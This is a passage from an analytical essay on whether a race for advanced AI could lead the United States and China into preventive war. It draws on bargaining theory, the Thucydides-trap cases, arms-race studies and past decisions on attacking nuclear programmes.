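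Powell also argues that the cost of deterrence can lead to war. Even if the balance of power is stable, a state may decide that removing a threat would cost less than continuing to deter it. With δ at 0.9, a burden of 0.3 a year for ever is equivalent to a cost of 3 today, so a war that cost less than 3 and ended the threat would look attractive. This argument seems weak for AI because companies expect to make money from the data centres they build, so staying in the race is not a pure loss in the way that spending on tanks is.

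Levy, another scholar of preventive war, argues that even limited shifts in power can trigger an attack, and that this is most likely when they cross an important military threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. AGI might look like such a threshold, but it is harder to tell when a country has reached it than when a country has tested a nuclear weapon, because people already disagree about whether AGI exists.

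In a volume of the series *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, Dale Copeland argues that the dangerous declining state is usually the strongest military power. When there are several great powers, a declining state needs clear military superiority before it will fight the others. When there are only two, it may attack even if it is only equal to its rival, or sometimes if it is weaker. In both cases, war becomes more likely as the decline looks deeper and harder to reverse. Copeland also rejects the older idea that rising states start major wars, arguing that a rising state does better by waiting until it is stronger.

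If the United States and China count as a two-power system, Copeland's theory implies that China could attack despite being weaker, provided it saw its decline as deep and permanent. Its models have trailed American ones by months, which doesn't look like that kind of decline, but its shortage of chips looks more like it.

### The RAND framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) applies this theory to AGI. Its framework has four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025).

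The first variable is the kind of shift in power that leaders expect. The danger grows if they think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and grows further if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. So far no American lead has lasted long. If China could build AGI seven months after the United States, roughly its average lag, it would have little reason to risk a war, unless those seven months were enough for an intelligence explosion.

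The case for preventive war also depends on how long an attack would hold back the shift in power. In Fearon's model, winning a war settles the dispute permanently, but bombing data centres might only delay an AI programme whose researchers and methods survive. Suppose a strike gained B three more years with half the stake. Those years would be worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), or about 1.2 today, so the strike would make sense only if B's losses from it were below 1.2. If the strike stopped the shift permanently, the same half share would be worth 4.5.

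Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend making AI infrastructure harder to destroy by spreading it out, hardening it and building spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, base a strategy on this resilience, borrowing from measures that helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. The advice is good, but if protecting the data centres takes three years, then by Powell's logic a rival already considering an attack would have a reason to strike before the work is finished.

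A third variable is how much a government would lose from each way of attacking, including through the retaliation it might bring. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI programme can steal, sabotage or impose sanctions first. It would lose far less from most of these options than from war, so the case for war depends on their failing.

Finally, leaders have to judge whether conflict is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count as conflict both a later war and a peace in which the stronger rival makes extreme demands. Fearon assumes in his model that the rising state will take all it can get. If B thinks there is a 40 percent chance of the shift and a 50 percent chance that A would exploit it, the chance of both is 20 percent, and the threshold in the example is 1.4 again. Each government's beliefs about the other's intentions matter as much in this calculation as its beliefs about AI.

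### Whether war is unlikely, and who would start it

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The first finding looks right for full-scale war. Leaders would have to expect a large, fast and lasting shift, believe that an attack could stop it, think that less drastic methods had failed, and accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. The AI takeoff would also have to be slow enough for the rival to notice before it was over, but too fast for the rival to catch up. IAPS thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, so this scenario isn't far-fetched.

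"Low" could describe any probability in the earlier range of 0.25 to 6 percent over ten years, though. RAND's list of six pathways to war also found a major war unlikely, but it isn't independent support because Burdette was its lead author too.

The LessWrong post is more pessimistic. It puts the chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive advantage at over 50 percent, and concludes that a war caused by AI is more likely than its author had previously thought. But the argument addresses only part of the framework, because it explains why rivals would be afraid but covers much less about whether an attack would work or what losses it would cause.

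Clark concludes instead that the risk depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will be immensely powerful. Anyone who advises governments therefore faces a dilemma, because telling leaders what advanced AI might do could make an attack more likely. Beliefs can also change quickly, so a low risk today might not stay low. In the worked example, going from a 20 percent chance of the shift to certainty raises the losses B will accept from 1.4 to 4. That could easily turn a limited strike from a bad idea into a tempting one, though 4 is still far below the losses from a nuclear war.

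The second finding is more surprising, because most people expect the country that is behind to attack. But a country with a monopoly on AGI also faces decline, since its advantage will shrink when its rival catches up. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.95 now and 0.5 once its rival also has AGI. In Fearon's version, with the rival making the offers, the leader attacks if the cost of war is below 8.5, compared with 4 for the country that was behind. In Powell's version, the threshold is the same for both countries, because the probability of winning shifts by 0.45 in each case. Bargaining theory alone therefore doesn't establish the finding.

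There are better reasons to believe it. A government that has AGI knows what the technology can do, while one that only fears a rival's AGI has to guess. The government with AGI might also be able to use it to find targets, defend itself and limit retaliation, which would make an attack more effective and less harmful to the attacker.

On the other hand, a country made that strong by a monopoly on AGI has less need for war, because it could threaten its rival, sabotage the rival's programme or demand inspections. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength to avoid an attack. A weaker country facing an AGI monopolist would be in that position. If the monopolist's lead is still growing, it also has no need to attack to stop its rival from catching up. And a war would leave the monopolist facing whatever part of its rival's nuclear arsenal survived.

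The finding is more convincing for limited attacks than for war. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says "preventive attacks", rather than preventive war, are more likely when the aim is to preserve a monopoly. The United States is currently more likely than China to get a monopoly, so if this finding is correct, Washington could be the one deciding whether to attack, even though China is behind.

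### What declining states usually do

Preventive war is only one response to decline, and not a common one. A declining state can build up its forces, find allies or give up some of its commitments. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, looked at eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power lost its place in the ranking of the world's largest economies for at least five years. Their International Security policy brief, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports that the declining state cut back its commitments in eleven to fifteen of these cases. In one to four of them, or 6 to 22 percent, war broke out close to the time the ranking changed.

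Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Those in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, compared with 1.75 for the average great power. But declining states mostly didn't build up their militaries. Their military spending grew by 2.2 percent over five years, compared with 8.4 percent in the others.

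These results are consistent with Copeland's claim that a declining power began each of the major wars in the historical record, since most major wars could follow a decline even though most declines end peacefully. Copeland starts from wars and looks for an earlier decline. MacDonald and Parent's approach, which starts from declines and checks whether war followed, is more useful for predicting what the United States or China will do.

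Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, objects that economic output is a poor measure of decline because leaders act on their fears. The data miss the case of Germany before 1914, whose leaders were deeply worried about Russia's growing strength. Zelikow still accepts the main argument and expects a larger set of cases, chosen by what leaders believed, to support it. Zelikow also thinks success is often more dangerous than decline because it makes governments overconfident. This view gives some support to the finding about AGI monopolies.

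The bigger problem in applying this evidence to AI is that AI could shift power much faster than the declines MacDonald and Parent studied. They found that the faster a power declined, the more it cut back, which is the opposite of what Powell's theory might suggest. But those declines were changes in economic rank that lasted for years. None is comparable to a situation in which a government learns that its rival may have a decisive advantage within months. New alliances take time to negotiate and might not help against such a rival.

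Concessions can be quicker, and the country that is ahead can make them. In Fearon's model, a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of the source of its new power. For AI, this might mean giving the rival access to the most advanced models, or accepting a limit on training that the rival could verify. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a set of game-theoretic models, suggests that one reason governments might agree to such limits is that misuse and misaligned AI threaten both countries. Cooperation could become possible in the models if they included these shared risks.

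## What past rivalries between rising and leading powers show

MacDonald and Parent found that between one and four of eighteen economic declines came with a war. The best-known study of rising and leading powers, by the political scientist Graham Allison and a team at Harvard, found a much higher rate. They looked for every case since about 1500 in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen, twelve of which ended in war. Allison named the pattern after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

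The leaders who would decide whether to go to war know about the Thucydides trap. Kennedy, writing for History.com, quotes Xi Jinping in 2015 denying that the trap exists but warning that great powers could create one through miscalculation. In Beijing in 2026, Xi asked Donald Trump whether their countries could "transcend" it.

### How Allison's team chose the cases

The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany since 1990.

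The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains how the team built its list of rivalries. The team noted every rivalry between a major rising and a major ruling power described in broad histories of the period, then compared these with specialist accounts. Where historians disagreed, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. It counted conflicts as wars if they met the common threshold of 1,000 deaths a year. The team used no numerical test to decide which states were "rising" or "ruling", and it admits that scholars have no agreed measure of national power.

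Historians may write more about rivalries that ended in war than about those that ended without war, which could bias Allison's list of cases toward war. Allison's team replies that it sought every case, not a sample, so the usual selection bias doesn't arise. That reply depends on the list being complete, but the team has also announced a second phase to look for cases it missed.

In Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable* on Allison's book, Rosemary Foot suggests some shifts in power that are missing from his list and did not lead to war. Japan became the world's second-largest economy and alarmed the United States so much that in 1990, 68 percent of Americans reportedly thought its economic threat was greater than the Soviet military threat. Japan, Germany and China also overtook the Soviet Union in economic size late in the century.

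Critics also object to how the team described the cases it included. Neville Morley, a classicist in Jackson's roundtable, finds it implausible to treat Britain and France in the 1990s as a single ruling power, or the First World War as mainly the result of Anglo-German rivalry. Allison's team also describes a rivalry in 1914 between Germany and a rising Russia. This makes the history more accurate, but it means Germany counts as both a rising power and a threatened one, and almost any war could fit a scheme that allows this.

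Rising powers started some of the twelve wars and leading powers started others, so the total doesn't show whether China or the United States is more likely to start a war. In the Belfer Center's accounts, France attacked the rising Hapsburgs in the 1520s and declared war on Prussia in 1870, hoping each time to stop a rival before it grew stronger. Bismarck, the Prussian leader, had worked hard to provoke the 1870 declaration. In other cases the rising power attacked, as when Sweden invaded Germany in 1630, Japan attacked the Russian fleet in 1904, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

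Scholars also disagree about whether the Greek text supports the idea of a Thucydides trap. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a review by Arthur Waldron, says two leading classicists proved long ago that it does not. Morley thinks that goes too far, though Thucydides wrote that Sparta was "compelled" to fight, not that war was inevitable, and gave several other causes. Even if Waldron is right about Thucydides, the sixteen later cases need to be judged separately.

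Allison doesn't present the trap as a law. The Belfer Center's page on his book, *Destined for War*, describes the book's purpose as preventing a war, not predicting one. Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that an appendix to the book addresses the complaint that sixteen cases are too few, and he reads this as an admission that the work might not survive statistical scrutiny. Both replies are reasonable, but they are somewhat inconsistent with how prominently Allison's team advertises "twelve of sixteen".

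### The rate after 1945

Neither of the two cases since 1945 ended in war, compared with twelve of the fourteen before. Under the uniform prior from the earlier base-rate calculation, the chance of war in the next case is the number of wars plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. Because a rivalry can last for generations, the table converts each result into a chance over ten years, assuming that a rivalry lasts fifty.

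| Cases counted | Wars | Chance of war in the next rivalry | Chance in any ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 12 of 16 | 72% | 23% |
| Before 1945 | 12 of 14 | 81% | 28% |
| Since 1945 | 0 of 2 | 25% | 6% |
| Since 1945, with Foot's four additions | 0 of 6 | 13% | 3% |

The last two rows are close to the low end of the earlier estimate of 5 to 15 percent for a US–China war, but they could easily change with a different reading of a few cases. If the date made no difference, the chance that both recent cases would be among the four peaceful ones is 4/16 × 3/15, or 5 percent. This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because one of the two cases is reunified Germany, which was in a military alliance with the powers it was supposedly threatening. Only the Cold War set two nuclear-armed rivals against each other, and a single case would be peaceful by chance one time in four.

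### Power transition theory

Allison's argument is a version of power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958. In this theory, the strongest state shapes international rules to suit itself. A challenger that dislikes those rules must accept them while it is weak. War becomes likely once the challenger is about as strong as the leader, because the challenger can then hope to win and the leader can still hope to stop it. The theory contradicts the older belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

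In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler tested whether major wars occur when one leading state overtakes another, using pairs of states between 1860 and 1975. In ten observations neither state was overtaking the other, and none of those pairs fought a major war. In the ten where one was overtaking, five did. On this evidence, the largest wars rarely happen unless one state is overtaking another, but overtaking leads to war only about half the time. Twenty observations is very few, and they aren't independent, because one world war can account for several of the pairs that fought.

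The results also depend on which countries count as contenders. Foot cites the political scientist Steve Chan, who notes that the American economy had passed Britain's by the 1870s, yet scholars testing the theory didn't treat the United States as a central contender before 1914. If they had, Germany overtaking Britain would no longer be the transition to explain.

Mira Rapp-Hooper, also in Jackson's roundtable, questions this logic because a rising state does better to wait, as Copeland also argues, and a leading state can rarely stop its rival's rise for good. She accepts that fear of decline contributed to many great-power wars but finds it hard to name one that a declining power started for that reason alone.

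Power transition theory and the bargaining theory of the previous section make opposite predictions about an American lead in AI. If AI carried the United States far ahead, war should become less likely according to Organski, because the two countries would be further from parity, but more likely according to Fearon and Copeland, because China would face a steep decline. There is little historical evidence to decide between the theories, since leading powers have seldom pulled away from a near-equal within a few years. The closest precedent may be the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, during which the Soviet Union didn't attack.

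### Germany and Russia before 1914

Germany's fear of Russia is the closest match to the theory of preventive war. By about 1910 Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan and from revolutionary unrest. In 1913 it announced a "grand program" to expand its army. According to the Belfer Center, observers expected Russian soldiers to outnumber German ones three to one by 1917.

Railways worried the German generals as well. They planned to fight a war on two fronts by defeating France quickly and then turning east, and they assumed that Russia would need six weeks to mobilise. French money was paying for new Russian lines that would cut this to two weeks. Germany could therefore see how far the balance of power would shift and roughly when, and many of its political and military leaders argued for fighting while they could still win. They also feared that Austria-Hungary, their only dependable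 ally, would collapse unless it crushed its enemies in the Balkans. After the assassination of the Austrian archduke in June 1914, Germany promised Austria-Hungary its full support.

In 1914, Russia's leaders knew that their army would be much stronger in three years, so they had good reason to put off war. But the country had backed down in the Balkan crisis of 1909, and they feared that abandoning Serbia would destroy Russia's standing in the region.

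Germany and Russia both had alternatives in 1914. Germany could have made its support for Austria-Hungary conditional, accepted British offers of mediation, or replaced its war plan with a defensive one that didn't depend on Russia's trains being slow. Russia could have delayed mobilising while diplomats negotiated. But it could not easily have reassured Germany about what it would do after its military build-up finished in 1917, because it faced the commitment problem that it could break any promise of restraint once it was stronger.

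Hugh White, a contributor to Jackson's roundtable, gives a different account of the same weeks. He argues that none of the main governments really wanted war, but each expected its rivals to back off, and by the time they realised their mistake they had staked too much prestige to retreat. Both accounts can be true. Germany was willing to take the risk because it feared Russia, and the risk turned into a war on such a scale because the governments misjudged each other's resolve.

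The German fear was so strong because it rested on a published programme with a date. Some forecasts about AI have dates too, but a general staff could not yet treat any of them as firmly as an army law and a railway timetable. A data centre under construction, with a known completion date and number of chips, would be the closest equivalent.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Between 1860 and 1913 Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 to 14.8 percent, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6. In the 1890s Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz began building a fleet to rival the Royal Navy, hoping Britain would treat Germany with more respect. But Britain depended on the sea for food and trade, and in 1902 the minister in charge of its navy, Lord Selborne, was convinced that Germany was designing its fleet for a war with Britain.

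Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each knew a lot about the other's naval strength. Germany set out its building plans in published laws, and battleships were easy to count. But in 1909, Britain ordered eight large warships instead of four because it wrongly believed Germany was secretly building faster. Britain also couldn't tell what Germany would do with its ships.

Britain also considered a preventive attack. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, suggested to Edward VII that Britain sink the German fleet in harbour before it grew too large, and the king was appalled. Instead, Britain outbuilt Germany and settled its old quarrels with France and Russia. Germany had meant its fleet to win British friendship, but the fleet gave it another likely enemy. The two governments tried to negotiate in 1912, but Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war,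 and Britain wouldn't leave France exposed.

Germany would have done better to stop at a smaller fleet. By 1912 it was putting more of its money into the army, and Britain had effectively won the naval race. Two years later Britain went to war mainly because a German victory over France would have overturned the balance of power in Europe. The naval race had already pushed Britain towards France and hardened opinion on both sides.

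If AI competition works in this way, it could make war more likely even if the two governments fight about something else. Export controls and rival alliances could become entrenched over a decade, leaving both sides less room to compromise in a crisis over another issue. The resulting war could still be considered a war over AI, because AI competition would have helped cause it.

### Britain and the United States around 1900

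Britain also faced a rising United States at the same time, and gave way to it. American economic output passed Britain's in the early 1870s and that of the entire British Empire by 1916. The American navy nearly tripled in tonnage between 1900 and 1910. A border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana caused a war scare in 1895, and a few weeks later the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, thought a war with the United States "something more than a possibility".

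British leaders recognized the trend. Selborne acknowledged in 1901 that the Americans could afford a larger fleet than Britain's whenever they chose to build one. The Admiralty quietly stopped counting the US Navy when it applied its rule that the Royal Navy should match the next two largest navies combined. In 1904 its senior admiral judged that Britain would lose a war with the United States so badly that it was "an utter waste of time to prepare for it".

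Britain gave ground on the Canadian border, fishing rights, Latin America and control of the future Panama Canal, and got almost nothing in return. The United States knew that it was growing and that Britain had worries closer to home, above all Germany. It could have demanded more and risked a clash, or offered something back to earn goodwill. It feared European interference in the Americas, and each British concession gave it less reason to fight.

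The British prime minister Lord Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power to a manageable level. He added that a country doesn't get two such chances. Although he clearly understood this reasoning for preventive war, he presided over much of Britain's retreat.

Britain could tolerate retreat because the United States wanted dominance of the western hemisphere, which damaged British pride and some British interests but didn't threaten Britain itself. Retreating also freed British ships for use against Germany. In Fearon's terms, the peace that Britain had to accept was a good one. Britain benefited from it again when American loans and troops helped it through the First World War.

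Britain's acceptance of an American lead is encouraging about rising powers in general, but less so about AI. China could live with an American lead in AI as Britain did if the lead brought mostly wealth. A lead that put the Communist Party's survival at Washington's mercy would be much harder to accept. The British case also suggests that the leader in an AI race could make its lead easier to accept by limiting its demands and making those limits believable.

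### Whether arms races cause wars

Arms races are common enough to study statistically, and scholars have argued over the results since 1979, when Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those (82 percent) led to war. Only 3 of the other 71 disputes (4 percent) did.

Hardly any relationship in the study of war is that strong, and critics soon found problems with how it was measured. Many of the pairs came from the two world wars, so a few events were counted repeatedly. Wallace's index multiplied the rates at which two countries were arming, so a surge by one of them could count as a race. In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated the study with a stricter measure and merged the duplicated disputes. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and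 that ten of the thirteen wars came without one. Those figures imply that only twelve disputes followed a build-up and three of them led to war. If one more of them had, the rate would have risen from 25 to 33 percent.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle whether arms races make disputes more likely to become wars by applying each competing measure of an arms race to each competing set of disputes. In every combination, arming was associated with a higher chance of war. Excluding the contested pairs from the world wars barely changed this result. Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as peaceful were between countries that were at war within five years. The Munich crisis of 1938, for example, counts as peacefully resolved if each dispute is treated separately.

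Another problem is that all three studies began with disputes, so they would have missed any arms race that prevented one by frightening both sides. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races among long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence. They also modeled the start of a dispute and its escalation to war separately, to check whether hostility between the rivals could explain both the arming and the fighting.

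That check can't remove the doubt entirely, because nobody can measure hostility well. In a made-up example, 80 of 100 hostile pairs of states race, and so do 20 of 100 calm pairs. Forty percent of the hostile pairs and 5 percent of the calm pairs go to war, whether or not they race. The 100 pairs that race then fight 33 wars and the other 100 fight 12, so racing appears to almost triple the risk of war even though it has no effect.

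Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research to establish whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Nioutsikos considers the debate still at a stalemate. The most likely explanation is that hostile states arm because they expect to fight, and the arming then gives each side new reasons to be afraid, as Tirpitz's fleet did in Britain. There is better evidence that arming does little to make a state safer. Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending improve deterrence only modestly.

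These studies measure military spending, but most AI spending is commercial. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two countries are racing to superintelligence yet. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Companies competing for customers probably create little of the risk that Wallace and Sample measured. More of that risk would apply if both governments took over the leading AI projects and directed them at each other.

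### The Cold War

The Cold War is the only long rivalry between two nuclear superpowers, and it had the features of a power transition. Official figures showed the Soviet economy growing by 7 percent a year between 1950 and 1970. The best-selling American economics textbook of the 1960s projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one by the mid-1980s. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union passed the United States in military spending and in iron and steel production. It then stagnated, and in 1991 it collapsed. If American leaders had fought a preventive war in the 1960s to stop the Soviet Union from overtaking the United States, they would have fought to prevent something that was not going to happen.

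The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, though their pilots fought over Korea in battles that both governments kept secret. Historians offer several reasons for the peace, and most put fear of nuclear destruction first, according to the Belfer Center. Distance also helped, since the two countries had no major land border or territory in dispute. Spy planes and satellites reduced dangerous misunderstandings. Both sides came to accept that they could fight through allies and clients but not directly. From 1972, arms-control treaties and later summits built some trust.

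Luck may also help explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war, including during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At Braumoeller's long-run rate of 2 percent a year, a 46-year period like 1945 to 1991 would pass without war about 40 percent of the time.

The US–China rivalry lacks some of these protections. The United States and the Soviet Union had no territorial dispute with each other like the one over Taiwan. The Soviet nuclear arsenal had reached rough parity with America's by the 1970s, but China's is much smaller. The United States and China also have no arms-control treaty like those of the Cold War.

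In other respects the rivalry is milder than the Cold War. White argues that China, unlike the Soviet Union, has no prospect of dominating Europe and Asia, because Russia, India and Europe stand in its way. Desch (2022), in *War Is a Choice, Not a Trap*, argues that geography and technology make it hard for China to dominate even its own region. The United States therefore has less to lose from China's rise than it had from Soviet expansion, and so less reason to fight.

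During the Cold War, Moscow believed that the United States would accept a nuclear war to hold Europe, because Americans thought their own survival depended on it. White concludes that if Americans don't feel that way about Asia, Beijing may doubt their threats and test them, which could lead to a war neither government wants. If Washington believed that Chinese superintelligence would threaten the United States itself, its threats would be more convincing, but it would also have a stronger motive to attack.

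Trade is the other large difference. The Soviet Union and the United States traded little with each other, while American and Chinese firms depend on each other for components as well as customers. Foot thinks this makes war more damaging than it was for earlier trading partners, because a country would lose its suppliers along with its markets. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners. And since Foot wrote in 2017, the American and Chinese governments have been trying to reduce their dependence on each other in the industries that AI needs.

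## Past decisions on attacking nuclear programmes

Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme before it produced its first weapon, which they believed would change the balance of power. These decisions are the closest precedents for an attack on a rival's AI, because the governments feared a single technology that might be ready by a particular date.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. That count predates the recent strikes on Iran. The earliest were Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, and only a handful happened in peacetime.

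### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology. After the Soviet Union rejected the proposal, the United States relied on deterrence.

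The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only about ten bombs in mid-1946. In May 1949 a military committee judged that a full atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Washington also thought it had more time, because American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

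Some prominent Americans still called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, according to Fuhrmann, although by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A policy paper written for President Truman in April 1950 rejected the idea, partly because a first strike probably wouldn't win the war and many Americans would find it repugnant.

The first country to build AGI could be in a similar position if it needed several years to turn AGI into usable military power.

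### The United States and China, 1961–1964

The best-documented decision concerns China's first bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that the Kennedy administration did much more than talk about an attack. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the decade.

Kennedy first looked for Soviet help, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest at their summit in June 1961. Two years later, Khrushchev told an American envoy that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

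American officials then looked at acting without Moscow. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid using American transport. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. By December the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a plan for conventional bombing. It needed a great many flights, which is probably why the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

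Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to work out what an attack would achieve. His study, finished in April 1964, compared four methods.

| Method | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Open American air attack | Complete destruction would take too many flights |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan couldn't do it alone, and American help would be obvious |
| Sabotage by agents in China | The United States had no suitable agents |
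| Parachuting in a 100-man team from Taiwan | It could do great damage but not destroy a facility completely |

The one large benefit Johnson saw in stopping the Chinese bomb was that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own. But the United States might not know where all the facilities were, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An attack would also delay the programme by only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. In the earlier bargaining example, keeping half the stake for four or five more years is worth about 1.5 to 1.8, while stopping the shift in power permanently is worth 4.5.

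An earlier study by Johnson questioned whether the danger was serious enough to justify action against China's nuclear programme. It concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China and Chinese weapons couldn't reach the United States.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test its bomb was better than attacking without provocation, and the president agreed. They kept the option of striking if the United States and China were already fighting. They also approached Moscow again about China's programme, but the Soviet ambassador took it for granted that China would have nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson think the president mainly wanted to avoid a war with China. He was also weeks away from an election and was running as the candidate of peace.

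China tested its first nuclear bomb on October 16, 1964. The day before, CIA scientists had written that a test could come at any time and would probably happen within six to eight months. American analysts had assumed for years that the bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A raid on only the suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou standing.

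Robert Johnson's studies may partly explain why the two presidents viewed much the same danger differently. Kennedy probably never saw the first study and died before the second, while Lyndon Johnson received summaries. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power. Not everyone expected this at the time, and George Rathjens, an arms-control official, objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

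### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and the Soviet Union had become its enemy. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border that March, and in August Moscow threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann believes the Soviet leaders seriously considered an attack, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether they meant the threat.

Soviet options ranged from more border fighting to air strikes on the nuclear sites, with conventional or nuclear weapons. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on the sites and got no encouragement. In September the Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

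The reasons for Soviet restraint are less well documented than the American ones. Even a few surviving Chinese weapons might have destroyed a Soviet city, and a conventional war against some 800 million people could have lasted for years. Moscow also had less reason to attack once China had agreed to talk. If the threat of attack helped bring about those talks without a war, a government worried about a rival's AI might well make a similar threat.

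### Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor supplied by France. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have used it to make several bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, didn't retaliate.

Scholars still argue about how much Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor achieved. Iraq lost the reactor but then put far more money and people into enriching uranium in secret. During the Gulf War ten years later, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities partly because the United States didn't know they existed. Fuhrmann cites evidence that attacks have delayed nuclear programmes, but whether this one did depends on how fast Iraq would have moved without it.

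Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor was a clearer success. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, which Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush later wrote that the US air force could have done it easily, but that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor on its own that September. Few governments complained, and Syria bulldozed the remains and isn't known to have built another.

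Both programmes depended on a single facility, and neither country was close to having a bomb. Iran was a much harder target. Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each facility, and the chances were independent, it would have a 53 percent chance of destroying all six.

### Iran since June 2025

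Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day campaign in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has since barred inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, from entering the bombed sites.

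As a result, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what happened to its most highly enriched uranium. According to Shafaq News, Iran hasn't accounted for 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The bombing also prevented an inspection of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) found that seventeen months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

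The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and this time a long war followed. In *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, a New York Times article from August, Jakes (2026) puts preventing an Iranian bomb first among President Trump's reasons. The officials and experts Jakes cites thought the war might have slowed the programme but hadn't stopped it.

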